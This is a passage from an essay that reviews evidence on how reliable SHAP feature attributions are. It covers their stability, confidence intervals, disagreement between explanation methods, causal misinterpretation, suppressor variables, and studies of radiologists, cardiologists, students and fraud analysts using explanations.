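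Part of the convergence follows from the study's design. At the largest sample size, each model is compared with an average that includes its own scores, so agreement is likely to rise as the subsets approach that size. The threshold of 128 comes from only five datasets. More data also can't settle every disagreement. If two columns are identical, even a million records would not determine which one a model should use.

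Explanations of models trained on very small samples sometimes agreed strongly even though the models predicted poorly. With more training data, agreement fell and then rose again. Someone who checked only agreement would therefore have trusted the explanations when the models had learned the least.

Whang and Stoyanovich compared the two sources of variation by changing the model's random seed and the explainer's seed separately. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on smaller datasets, and rerunning the explainer caused more on larger ones. This fits the results of Poiret and colleagues. If models become more alike with more data, estimation noise makes up more of the remaining disagreement.

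Yin and colleagues repeated their analysis with 20 random seeds, each time drawing a new background sample and retraining the network. Across the 190 pairs of runs, the rank correlation for the top 20 features averaged 0.94 (standard deviation 0.04), and every run had the same top seven. This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on one particular background sample, but weaker evidence that it holds up under retraining. They describe the network both as reinitialised and as retrained for 20 epochs from a saved checkpoint. If all the runs started from the same trained weights, the 20 networks would have been similar to one another.

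Their result also concerns a global ranking. Averaging over many employees cancels much of the noise in individual scores, so the explanation for one employee could change from run to run while the ranking stayed the same. Yin and colleagues used DeepExplainer, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, and any systematic error in the approximation would probably recur in all 20 runs.

### What a confidence interval covers

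A confidence interval reflects only the variation from what the researcher sampled. In the loan example, the method sampled feature orders, so the interval was for one applicant's exact SHAP value, given one model and one background.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, sample people instead, with their features and actual outcomes. Their target is

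$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}\,|\phi_j(X)|$$

which looks like the usual SHAP importance of feature $j$. But $\phi_j$ here is the marginal SHAP value for the true regression function, meaning the average outcome among people with given features. Nobody knows this function, so researchers have to estimate it.

The obvious approach is to train a model, compute its SHAP values and treat their average absolute size like any other sample mean. The resulting interval may be centred in the wrong place, because errors in the model bias the average and generally shrink too slowly as the sample grows. Whitehouse and colleagues correct for this in three steps:

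1. They estimate the regression function and its SHAP values on one part of the data.
2. On a separate part, they add correction terms, one of which uses the gaps between people's actual outcomes and the predictions.
3. They replace the absolute value, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

The corrected estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which gives a standard confidence interval. The proof assumes that the first-stage estimates improve fast enough and that the mixed inputs marginal SHAP creates could occur in real data. An exact copy of a column violates the second assumption, because the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur. The normal approximation also fails for a feature that is irrelevant everywhere, and Whitehouse and colleagues suggest a minimum interval width for that case.

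The interval is for a feature's average importance in the population, not for its importance to one applicant's score or to the bank's own model. Suppose postcode adds nothing to the prediction of repayment once the other features are known, but the bank's model uses it anyway. With enough data, the interval for postcode would shrink towards zero, and an auditor who concluded from this that the bank's model ignored postcode would be wrong.

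*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a φ-table to SHAP rankings. The φ-table describes a particular model. The method fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from the features with the highest average absolute SHAP values. The table lists each of these features with its SHAP importance, its regression coefficient and a confidence interval for the coefficient.

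Readers could easily mistake the coefficient's interval for one around the SHAP importance, which has none. If a model returns $x^2$ and $x$ is spread evenly around zero, $x$ has high SHAP importance but a coefficient of zero, because the output rises as $x$ moves away from zero in either direction. An interval around zero would be correct, but it would not mean that the feature is unimportant. Kim and colleagues also point out that the intervals don't account for having used SHAP to choose the features. With a different sample, SHAP might have selected different features for the table.

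They checked the intervals on seven datasets, generating outcomes from a known formula and training a random forest on them. The intervals contained the reference coefficient at least 97% of the time on six datasets, but only 75% of the time on California house prices. These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because they computed the reference coefficients from the full dataset, which includes the sample used for the intervals.

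In another experiment, Kim and colleagues measured how stable the coefficients were under resampling and how much of the variation in the model's output the regression reproduced.

| Dataset | Stability (1 means no change) | Share of variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| California housing | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The bike sharing summary was more stable than the other summary but described its model less well. A straight line fitted to a curve can have nearly the same slope in every sample and still describe the curve poorly.

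### When explanation methods disagree

Many practitioners compare several explanation methods instead of rerunning one. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

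Krishna and colleagues derived six measures of agreement from the interviews. Suppose one method ranks the top four features behind a loan refusal as income (−), debt (−), savings (+) and age (+). Another ranks them as income (−), debt (+), age (+) and job tenure (−).

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both lists | 3 of 4 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 2 of 4 |
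| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2 of 4 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and sign | 1 of 4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of chosen features in the same order | 3 of 3 for income, debt and age |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the order of the chosen features | 1 for income, debt and age |

The same two explanations score from 0.25 to 1 depending on the measure of agreement, so saying that methods agree means little without specifying the measure. Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods, using four datasets and eight models, and found frequent disagreement across model and data types.

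Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 24 thought that the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP returns contributions that add up to a total. Yet most of them expected the top features, their order and their signs to match. These can differ for the same reason. In the linear models used earlier, the coefficients and the SHAP scores gave a feature different ranks and signs, though neither was wrong.

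Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on and why. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

One of the earlier interviewees described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it. The interviewee would trust the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. This is a test of plausibility. If the model had learned to favour bankrupt applicants, the bank would need to see the second explanation.

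*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods disagree less about it, with the developer controlling how much they disagree. This could be worthwhile if the resulting model is simpler and easier to explain. But the training changes the model, so agreement about the new model can't show which method was right about the old one. Explanation methods would agree completely about a model that returned the same output for everyone, because they would all give every feature a score of zero.

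### What agreement and disagreement are evidence of

Researchers also use one explanation method to validate another. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists 19 studies that compare explanations this way. Five of them use SHAP as the reference, which the catalogue attributes to SHAP's solid theoretical grounding. Seven others compare several methods and treat high agreement as a sign of reliability. The catalogue also cites Kumar and colleagues' warning that such comparisons may pass on shared biases.

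Methods can agree because they make the same mistake. Slack and colleagues built models to deceive explainers. Each model first checks whether an input looks like a real person's data, then decides by race if it does and by a harmless decoy feature if it doesn't. SHAP and LIME both run the model on artificial inputs, so both could attribute its decisions to the decoy, and their agreement would make the false explanation more convincing.

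Several methods can be equivalent for a given model, as SHAP and two gradient methods were for the linear probe of GPT-2, and their agreement is then no extra evidence that an explanation is correct. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. For example, marginal SHAP relies on artificial inputs, while AXE tests a ranking using only real cases.

Agreement between models has similar limits. Yin and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.85 between the explanations of four types of model. They called this external validation that the pattern came from the data rather than from the resampling or the choice of explainer. But they trained all four models on the same resampled data and explained them all with versions of SHAP, so either the resampling or SHAP could have contributed to the agreement.

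Disagreement is most informative when two methods should return the same number. KernelSHAP and Interventional TreeSHAP should match if they explain the same output with the same background data. Any gap is an error, usually because KernelSHAP needs more samples, although a mistake in the set-up could also cause it.

Marginal and conditional scores agree when the features are independent, so a gap between correctly computed scores means that the features depend on each other. The user can then look for the correlated columns and decide which version answers their question.

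## Whether SHAP rankings describe the world

Even an exact, faithful and stable SHAP ranking may describe only a model. Many researchers want to know which measurements are associated with a disease, or what makes a customer leave. They therefore move from "the model relies on this feature" to "this feature matters for the outcome", often without noticing that these are different claims. Oka and colleagues objected to this step in their letter about circular RNA.

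Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, measured how often business researchers treat explanations of a model as findings about the data. From more than 700 papers, they collected 150 that had used SHAP or LIME to explain a model, 91% of them with SHAP. In 42% of the 150, the researchers clearly drew conclusions about the data, and in another 15% the wording could be read that way. In one paper, the researchers advised hotel managers to plan their services around the SHAP results. Leading journals had published 76% of the clear cases and 73% of the whole sample (109 of 150), so their reviewers don't seem to have filtered the practice out.

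### What the step assumes

Inferring what matters in the world from a SHAP ranking requires four premises. The model must predict well on new data, correlations among the features must not shift credit to the wrong ones, no unmeasured factor may drive both a feature and the outcome, and the researcher must define "matters". *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König et al., 2020) lists poor generalisation, dependent features and unjustified causal interpretations among the common mistakes.

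Equally accurate models can rank the same features differently, so a model's accuracy doesn't establish that its SHAP ranking describes the world. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four types of model on ten features of 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to identify those who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but body mass index ranked third in one, seventh in another and last in the other two. These ranks can't all describe how body mass index relates to heart attacks. Salih and colleagues add that a feature strongly associated with the outcome can score low because the model already gets the same information from a correlated feature.

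Even models of the same type can rank two features in different orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports results from 50 retrained models on a standard breast cancer dataset. Two size measurements, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the SHAP ranking flipped 48% of the time. If a paper trained only one model and reported that perimeter matters more than area, that order would be close to random.

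SHAP's documentation contains a good example of the third premise, the absence of confounding. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers and trained a model to predict which would renew a subscription. According to SHAP, customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and customers with bigger discounts were less likely to.

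Both patterns exist in the data and help the model predict. But customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs, and sales staff give the biggest discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. The training data don't include how much each customer needs the product, so the model can't separate the effect of that need from the other effects.

The same simulation shows why a researcher has to define "matters". A feature could matter because it is associated with the outcome, because it improves predictions when the other features are already known, or because changing it would change the outcome.

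| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | Associated with renewal | Adds to the other features | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More bugs, higher score | Yes | Yes | None |
| Discount | Bigger discount, lower score | Yes | Yes | Slightly more renewals |
| Advertising spending | More spending, higher score | Yes | No | None |
| Regional economy | Better economy, higher score | Yes | Yes | More renewals |

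Advertising is the most dangerous row because nobody would find its plot surprising. In the simulation, advertising spending on a customer depends only on usage and the time since the last upgrade. The model has both columns, but it uses advertising as a summary of them. A manager who read the plot as causal would raise the advertising budget without gaining any renewals.

### An unrelated feature with a large score

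A feature can be important to a good model even if it has no association with the outcome. Suppose the outcome $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the model has two features. One is a mixed reading, $z + d$, where $d$ is noise, and the other is a noise reading, $d$ alone. The noise is independent of $z$ and is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability.

A model with only the noise reading can do no better than guess. With only the mixed reading, it can be right only two-thirds of the time, because a reading of 1 could mean $z = 1$ with no noise or $z = -1$ with noise of 2. The best model subtracts the noise reading from the mixed reading, which leaves exactly $z$, so it is always right. Statisticians call a feature like the noise reading a suppressor. The 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' demonstration could help a linear model in the same way.

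When $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, the readings are 3 and 2. Both average zero in the background data, so the marginal SHAP values are

$$\phi_{\text{mixed}} = 1 \times (3 - 0) = 3, \qquad \phi_{\text{noise}} = -1 \times (2 - 0) = -2$$

The SHAP scores add up to the output of 1, as they should. The score of −2 is also faithful to the model, because replacing the noise reading with its average would change the output from 1 to 3. But anyone who took it to mean that the noise reading is related to $z$ would be wrong.

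The global ranking is no better. The mean absolute scores are 1.67 for the mixed reading and 1.33 for the noise reading. Together, the two readings recover $z$ exactly, so if the data also contained a feature with a real but weaker relation to $z$, the best linear model would give it no weight. That feature would score 0 and rank below the noise reading.

Conditional SHAP helps only in some cases. For the readings 3 and 2, it gives scores of 1 and 0, because a mixed reading of 3 implies $z = 1$. For the readings 1 and 0, the mixed reading doesn't determine $z$ by itself, and each feature gets ½.

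In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived the general formulas for Gaussian noise. Marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give the suppressor a non-zero score when the noise in the two features is correlated.

One kind of Shapley value did give the suppressor a score of zero. Its value function measures how well the model fits the outcome, and each feature's contribution is its weight times its correlation with the outcome. The suppressor is uncorrelated with the outcome, so its contribution is zero. When Wilming and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each coalition, the suppressor got a non-zero score again.

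### Whether unrelated features should score zero

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method is unfit for most of its advertised purposes if it gives credit to suppressors. They want attributions to have the "statistical association property", which means that a feature may receive a non-zero score only if it is associated with the outcome.

Their medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. A doctor who saw age near the top of the ranking might conclude that the disease is related to age. If she already knew that it isn't, she might reject a good model. The same problem affects a hospital that looks through the top features of a mortality model for treatments to change.

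Removal tests don't help here. Setting the noise reading to its average lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 67%, so this suppressor appears to be an important feature. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such tests share the limitations of the methods they are meant to check.

A defender of SHAP can reply that SHAP doesn't claim to meet this demand. Dillon and colleagues describe SHAP as a way to show the correlations a model has picked up, which doesn't make those correlations causal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier statement of the same demand, itself distinguishes "importance as influence on the model decision" from importance as a statistical relation to the outcome. A score of zero for the noise reading would misdescribe the model, and an engineer who trusted that score and deleted the column would lose a third of the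 correct predictions.

I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the score, but it doesn't help a researcher who reports the score as a finding about a disease. Marginal SHAP measures how the model's output changes when one column changes and the others stay the same. If the noise changed, both readings would change together and the model's output would stay the same. The score of −2 therefore describes a change to one reading alone, which no event in the world would produce.

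The association property is also too strict for some purposes. Suppose half the population carries each of two gene variants, independently of the other, and a disease occurs in people who have exactly one of them. Neither variant is associated with the disease by itself, as in the earlier model with two yes-or-no inputs. A method with the association property would have to give both variants zero, yet Haufe and colleagues mention that researchers hope to discover complex interactions between genes with these methods.

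Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at one feature at a time isn't enough. (Their example, the product of two yes-or-no features, doesn't show this, because each feature is associated with the product.) They propose keeping the Shapley formula and adding causal knowledge.

In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Diabetes adds 40 to the reading, each unit of carbohydrate adds 0.4, and 15% of patients have diabetes. By their formula, a reading of 139 means a 91% chance of diabetes if the patient ate 60 units of carbohydrate, but only 0.3% if she ate 110, because the larger breakfast already explains the high reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. That inference from the reading is sound, but it would be absurd to advise patients to eat larger breakfasts to avoid diabetes.

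A causal version of SHAP scores breakfast by how much information it would give about diabetes if someone had set the glucose reading by hand. It would give none, so breakfast scores zero. To calculate this, a researcher needs a diagram of the causal relations among all the variables, and the method assumes that no hidden factor is missing from it. A researcher using SHAP to find out what causes a disease is unlikely to have such a diagram.

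### The simulations by Ragodos and colleagues

Ragodos and colleagues tested whether explanations recover effects that exist in the data. They simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and approved or rejected them by a weighted sum, in which credit score had the largest weight. They trained a neural network with an AUC of 0.93 and explained its predictions for 100 applicants. They then checked whether each attribution score had the same sign as the true effect, whether the features were in the right order, and whether the largest effects were at the top.

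SHAP did no better than random numbers on signs and order, and LIME beat it on all three measures. Another 100 datasets were then generated with independent features, and the models were between 82% and 99% accurate on them. With more than 20 features, SHAP's average for signs was generally below 50%.

Much of this poor result comes from comparing the sign of a SHAP value with the sign of the feature's effect. Ragodos and colleagues note that a linear model's SHAP values depend on how far each feature is from its average as well as on its weight. An applicant with a below-average credit score should get a negative SHAP value for it, even though a higher credit score helps everyone. If about half of all applicants are below average, exact SHAP values for a perfect model would match the sign of the effect about half the time. The test does show that many papers are wrong to read a positive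 SHAP value as a positive effect, but it is not evidence that SHAP misdescribed the network.

The study also tested dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average, which recovers the feature's weight when the model is linear. This raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. The signs became much more accurate for credit score but less accurate for marriage and having a cosigner, two correlated features. One weakness of the adjustment is that it divides by nearly zero when an applicant's value for the feature is close to average.

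With the adjusted scores, the simulations are more informative about what goes wrong:

- **Accuracy of the model.** Agreement with the true effects improved as the network's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.99, but even the best network's explanations got some signs wrong.
- **Correlated features.** Agreement improved when credit score and having a cosigner no longer depended on other features.
- **Complexity.** A network with two hidden nodes gave better SHAP results on several measures than one with 100, at almost the same accuracy.

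The effect of correlation may arise partly because SHAP and the benchmark define a feature's effect differently. Missed payments lower an applicant's credit score, and Ragodos and colleagues count this indirect harm as part of the true effect of missed payments. Marginal SHAP holds the credit score fixed when it changes the missed payments, so it would attribute the same harm to the credit score. SHAP could therefore disagree with the benchmark even if the network had learned the approval rule perfectly.

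In a final test on real home loans, the adjusted SHAP values came closer to the coefficients of a published regression for all but two features. This shows that SHAP values can be made to resemble regression coefficients, but those coefficients could misrepresent the causes of approval.

There seems to be no independent replication yet. Repeating the comparison with raw SHAP values would add little, because the result largely follows from how SHAP values are calculated. The experiments on adjusted scores would be worth repeating, since they rely mainly on one simulated loan dataset and a second one in an appendix.

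### What could confirm that a feature matters

The evidence a researcher needs depends on what she is claiming. If she claims that a feature is associated with the outcome, she can compare the two in new data, without a model. The noise reading would fail this test. If she suspects an interaction, such as one between the two gene variants, she has to test the features together.

If the question is about a feature's predictive value, an analyst can retrain the model without that feature and compare the two models' errors on new cases. Features that carry the same information should be removed together, because a retrained model can use the remaining ones to make up for losing one. The same problem can arise in ROAR, which removes features and retrains the model.

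The best test of a causal claim is an experiment. The subscription company could assign discounts at random, so that they no longer depended on how much a customer needed the product, and then count the renewals. Because this test doesn't use SHAP, a positive result would support the claim about discounts but would not show that the SHAP values were faithful.

Where an experiment is impossible, causal analysis can sometimes replace it. Dillon and colleagues use a technique called double machine learning to estimate the effect of advertising:

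1. They predict advertising spending from the factors that might affect both spending and renewal.
2. They predict renewal from the same factors.
3. They test whether the part of renewal that these factors don't predict goes with the part of spending that they don't predict.

The test correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85), as the simulation contains none. The test works for advertising because the data include usage and upgrades. The company couldn't use the test this way for bug reports because it never recorded how much each customer needed the product.

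Replication in new data protects against chance findings if the researchers train new models, but it offers little protection against confounding. Bug reports will correlate with renewals next year for the same reason they did this year. A stricter replication would use data from a setting where the suspected confounder works differently, such as a company that gives every customer the same discount.

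### Using SHAP to find hypotheses

Ragodos and colleagues advise researchers to use explanations to propose hypotheses but never to confirm them. They cite a restaurant study in which Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might affect survival, then estimated the effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose.

Christoph Molnar, who has written a book on interpreting models with SHAP, makes a broader case for imperfect methods in Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He objects to "explainability perfectionism", the view that people shouldn't use a method until somebody has defined exactly what it measures. He argues that critics can always construct a case in which a method misleads, but that this doesn't show the method does more harm than good.

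He supports this with plots in which SHAP values reproduce the slope of a linear model and the curves of an additive one. He also reports that different methods have usually given him a coherent picture of a model. This is reasonable evidence that SHAP is connected to what models do, but not that it describes the world outside them, since SHAP would also perfectly reproduce the slope for the noise reading.

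His argument works better for hypotheses, because a later test can catch the mistakes. Suppose ten of 1,000 genes affect a disease and a laboratory can afford to test 20. Twenty genes chosen at random would include 0.2 of the ten on average. If the top 20 in a SHAP ranking included four, the laboratory would do twenty times better than chance, although 16 of its 20 leads were false. A paper that published the same 20 genes as findings would be wrong about 80% of them. (These numbers are invented.)

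Molnar thinks it is hardly feasible to show whether explanation methods do more good than harm overall, because that would take a representative sample of their uses and a way to measure success. A single laboratory has an easier task, since it can count how many of its leads are confirmed by testing. It should compare that number with the result of a simpler method, such as ranking genes by their correlation with the disease, because beating random choice is not enough to justify using SHAP. It should also test the genes closely correlated with each top-ranked gene, in case the model relied on a gene that is merely correlated with the one that affects the disease.

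## What domain experts can validate

Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a gene matters, but many users of SHAP have no such test and ask an expert instead. An expert, such as a radiologist or a fraud analyst, can judge whether an explanation makes sense, or do her job with and without it while researchers measure her results. Her judgement is evidence that the explanation is plausible, and her results are evidence that it is useful. Whether the explanation is faithful to the model is a separate question.

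### An X-ray model that reads the hospital's marker

Suppose a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. Each hospital prints its own text marker in the corner of its images, and one treats far more pneumonia patients than the other. The model can then predict fairly well from the marker alone, but this would not work at a third hospital with a different marker.

A radiologist who checks the model's heat maps expects them to highlight the lungs.

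| | Map highlights the lungs | Map highlights the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses the lungs | Faithful, and she approves it | Unfaithful, and she rejects it |
| Model uses the marker | Unfaithful, and she approves it | Faithful, and she rejects it |

Her verdict depends only on the column, because she can see the map but not what the model uses.

The maps she approves can still be mostly faithful if most models work as she expects. In an invented example, 90 of 100 models use the lungs, 10 use the marker, and the heat map highlights the region the model uses for 80% of each kind. She approves the 74 maps that highlight the lungs, and 72 of them are faithful. If 90 of the models use the marker instead, she approves 26 maps, and only 8 are faithful. The value of her approval therefore depends on how many models use the lungs, which is what the hospital wanted to find out.

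Tests against expert annotations have the same weakness. Typically, radiologists outline the diseased area in advance and software measures how much of the heat map falls inside the outline. A faithful heat map of the marker-reading model would score zero, while a program that coloured the lungs in every image would score well.

### When an expert's surprise is valuable

The maps that the radiologist rejects are more useful than the ones she approves. In the first group of 100 models, 26 have maps that highlight the marker, including 8 of the 10 models that use it. The hospital can test those 26 by replacing one hospital's marker with the other's and leaving the rest of the image unchanged. If the prediction changes, the model uses the marker. Testing 26 models chosen at random would find only two or three of the 10.

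The hospital can use her surprise to decide where to look, then use the swap to find out whether the map or the model is at fault. If it skips the swap, it may blame the explanation method and keep the model. It might even switch to a method whose maps look more sensible, and lose its only warning of a problem with the model.

An expert's knowledge of how the data were produced can matter as much as her knowledge of the subject. A radiologist can recognize a bright corner of an image as a marker and know who put it there, while an engineer might dismiss it as noise. Similarly, a fraud analyst might see a high SHAP value for a column that her colleagues fill in only after they start investigating a payment. The model won't have that information when a new payment arrives, so its test results overstate how well it will perform. SHAP can show that the model uses the column, but recognizing the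 problem takes someone who knows what the column means.

### Heart specialists who liked SHAP

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction, a patient's risk that heart failure would suddenly get worse. One was a SHAP bar chart, another was a table of counterfactuals (changes to the patient's blood values that would alter the prediction), and the third was an Anchors rule (a few values that are enough to produce the prediction).

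Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and ten said it matched their clinical judgement. One cardiologist had expected the blood marker NT-proBNP to matter most, and the chart ranked it highest. Participants also liked the bars and colours, which they could take in quickly.

This is good evidence about how to present a prediction to busy doctors, but weak evidence that the SHAP values were faithful, even setting aside the X-ray problem, because the participants saw only one case. Two cardiologists, each with more than 40 years' experience, had also reviewed that case and its explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews, so the 15 participants might never have seen an absurd explanation if SHAP had produced one.

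Some participants also inferred more from the chart than it showed. When Haas and colleagues asked what it conveyed about the accuracy of the prediction, nine made positive comments. SHAP values don't measure accuracy, since they add up to the model's output whether that output is right or wrong. The model used for the chart was trained on only 173 sets of results from 118 patients, and Haas and colleagues consider it inadequate for clinical use.

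The participants were more critical of the counterfactuals. One cardiologist objected that a suggested sodium level would be incompatible with life. He also warned that a suggestion to raise haemoglobin might lead someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. These judgements concern patients rather than the workings of the random forest, so doctors are well qualified to make them.

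A SHAP chart shows only the patient's own values, not the artificial patients on which marginal SHAP runs the model, so an expert has fewer chances to object that a case is unrealistic. Researchers could show a doctor 50 of these artificial patients and ask how many could exist. If she rejected most of them, the scores would depend heavily on the model's predictions for impossible patients. A doctor can also judge whether the background data are a sensible comparison group.

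### Making it harder to approve everything

Experts who see an explanation can easily convince themselves that they would have predicted it. Haas and colleagues cite an earlier warning that SHAP can reinforce this confirmation bias and create a false sense of understanding. Researchers can reduce the bias by changing how they collect experts' judgements.

One way to use domain experts is to record their expectations before anyone sees a SHAP value. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) did this with students instead of experts in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*. They gave 20 students descriptions of pupils at two Portuguese schools and asked how each fact, such as a previous failure, affected a pupil's chance of belonging to the class the model predicted. They then compared the answers with the SHAP values for the same pupils. They report strong agreement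 for most cases, but they count a weighted rank correlation above 0.20 as strong. Readers can see how lenient that standard is because the students' expectations were recorded, which wouldn't be possible if an expert had only said that the explanations matched their experience.

It also helps if the expert doesn't know which method produced an explanation or whether the prediction was correct, and ideally the interviewer shouldn't know either. One of the two interviewers in the heart failure study had helped develop the prototype, so participants may have been politer about it than they would have been with a stranger.

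A placebo explanation looks like a real one but isn't based on how the model handled the case. Suppose a radiologist approves 85% of real heat maps and 80% of maps taken from other patients. Nearly all of her approval then has nothing to do with how the model handled the patient she was reviewing, which the 85% alone would not have shown. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) included a placebo in a large experiment on decision-making and found that feature attributions helped people only marginally.

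The placebo explanation has to be believable. Experts can reject a list of absurd features without learning anything about the model, so a SHAP chart can easily outscore it. A harder control would list the features that other experts had said they expected to matter. If doctors rated that list as highly as the SHAP chart, their ratings would show only that the chart had met their expectations.

### Students checking a model's alerts

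Measuring performance avoids some of these problems because researchers can compare an expert's decisions with what happened. Weerts and colleagues tested whether SHAP helps people decide which of a model's alerts are false alarms. Their 159 participants were mostly students with some knowledge of machine learning, not domain experts.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates looked at people whom a random forest had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. Each student judged ten of these predictions twice, first with the person's details and the model's confidence score, and then with exact TreeSHAP values as well. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. Weerts and colleagues also tested whether the data could rule out a difference large enough to matter (an equivalence test), and they ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction.

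That is a stronger result than the usual "no significant difference", but the design may have hidden an effect. The students had committed to an answer before they saw the SHAP values, and people are often reluctant to change their minds. The test also treated 978 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from about a hundred students.

In the second experiment, 57 participants saw each case only once, either with or without SHAP. They judged predictions about pupils' maths results from 13 features. SHAP again made no significant difference to how often they were right, but this null result is much less informative than the first. If people were right 60% of the time without SHAP, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy with it would run from about 42% to 80%.

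SHAP did change what the participants thought about. When they explained their decisions about one pupil, 2 of 20 people without SHAP mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 who had seen a large SHAP value for it. For another pupil, 1 of 28 people without SHAP mentioned paid maths classes, compared with 4 of 16 with SHAP, although the SHAP value was only −0.01. Directing people's attention to a feature evidently isn't enough to improve their decisions.

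The written reflections from the first experiment suggest a reason. Students tended to treat an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct, and to trust the model less when the explanation was counter-intuitive. Doubting a strange explanation is sensible, but false alarms can have intuitive explanations too. For example, a false alarm about a 45-year-old professional with a university degree who earns $40,000 would probably have an intuitive explanation, because a person would make the same mistake for the same reason.

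### Fraud analysts and the cost of a mistake

Professionals might get more out of SHAP than students did. In a 2021 study, Jesus and colleagues tested explanations with three fraud analysts, who decided whether to accept card payments to a large online retailer (described in Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024). The analysts saw the payment data alone, the data with a model's risk score, or the data and score with an explanation from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for tree models. Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations significantly improved accuracy.

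In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and new payments, under conditions closer to the real job. They reduced the share of fraudulent payments from half to 15%, the actual rate among the payments that analysts review.

The proportion of payments that are fraudulent can determine whether an explanation appears to help. Suppose an explanation makes analysts more suspicious, so that they catch 60% of frauds instead of 50% but also block 13% of honest customers instead of 10%. Accuracy rises from 70% to 73.5% if half the payments are fraudulent, but falls from 84% to about 83% if 15% are.

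Because the retailer cares about revenue rather than accuracy as such, Amarasinghe and colleagues measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted an approved fraud as a loss of three times its value and a blocked honest sale as a loss of 0.8 times its value. Given one fraudulent payment of $2,000 and three honest ones of $100 each, an analyst who approves all four is right about three of them but costs the retailer $6,000, while an analyst who blocks all four is right about only one but costs it $240.

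They also let analysts pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts reviewed 500 payments under each condition.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% |
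| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it didn't clearly save money. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change revenue, accuracy or the number of payments passed on. TreeSHAP made the analysts about 16 seconds slower.

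Part of that delay may come from payments the analysts passed to a senior colleague, rather than from reading. Amarasinghe and colleagues added 600 seconds for each of these payments, and the average times appear to include this added time. Analysts passed on 2.2% of payments with the score alone and 3.2% with TreeSHAP, a difference that would account for 6 of the 16 seconds. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the rest, because TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and the placebos came last. Practice alone can't explain the delay, since it should have made them faster at each stage.

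The analysts could tell the real explanations from the placebos. They were more confident with the real ones, and they rated the information much lower when the features were random or irrelevant. Yet they made about equally good decisions with both. If Amarasinghe and colleagues had collected only ratings, they would have concluded that SHAP helped.

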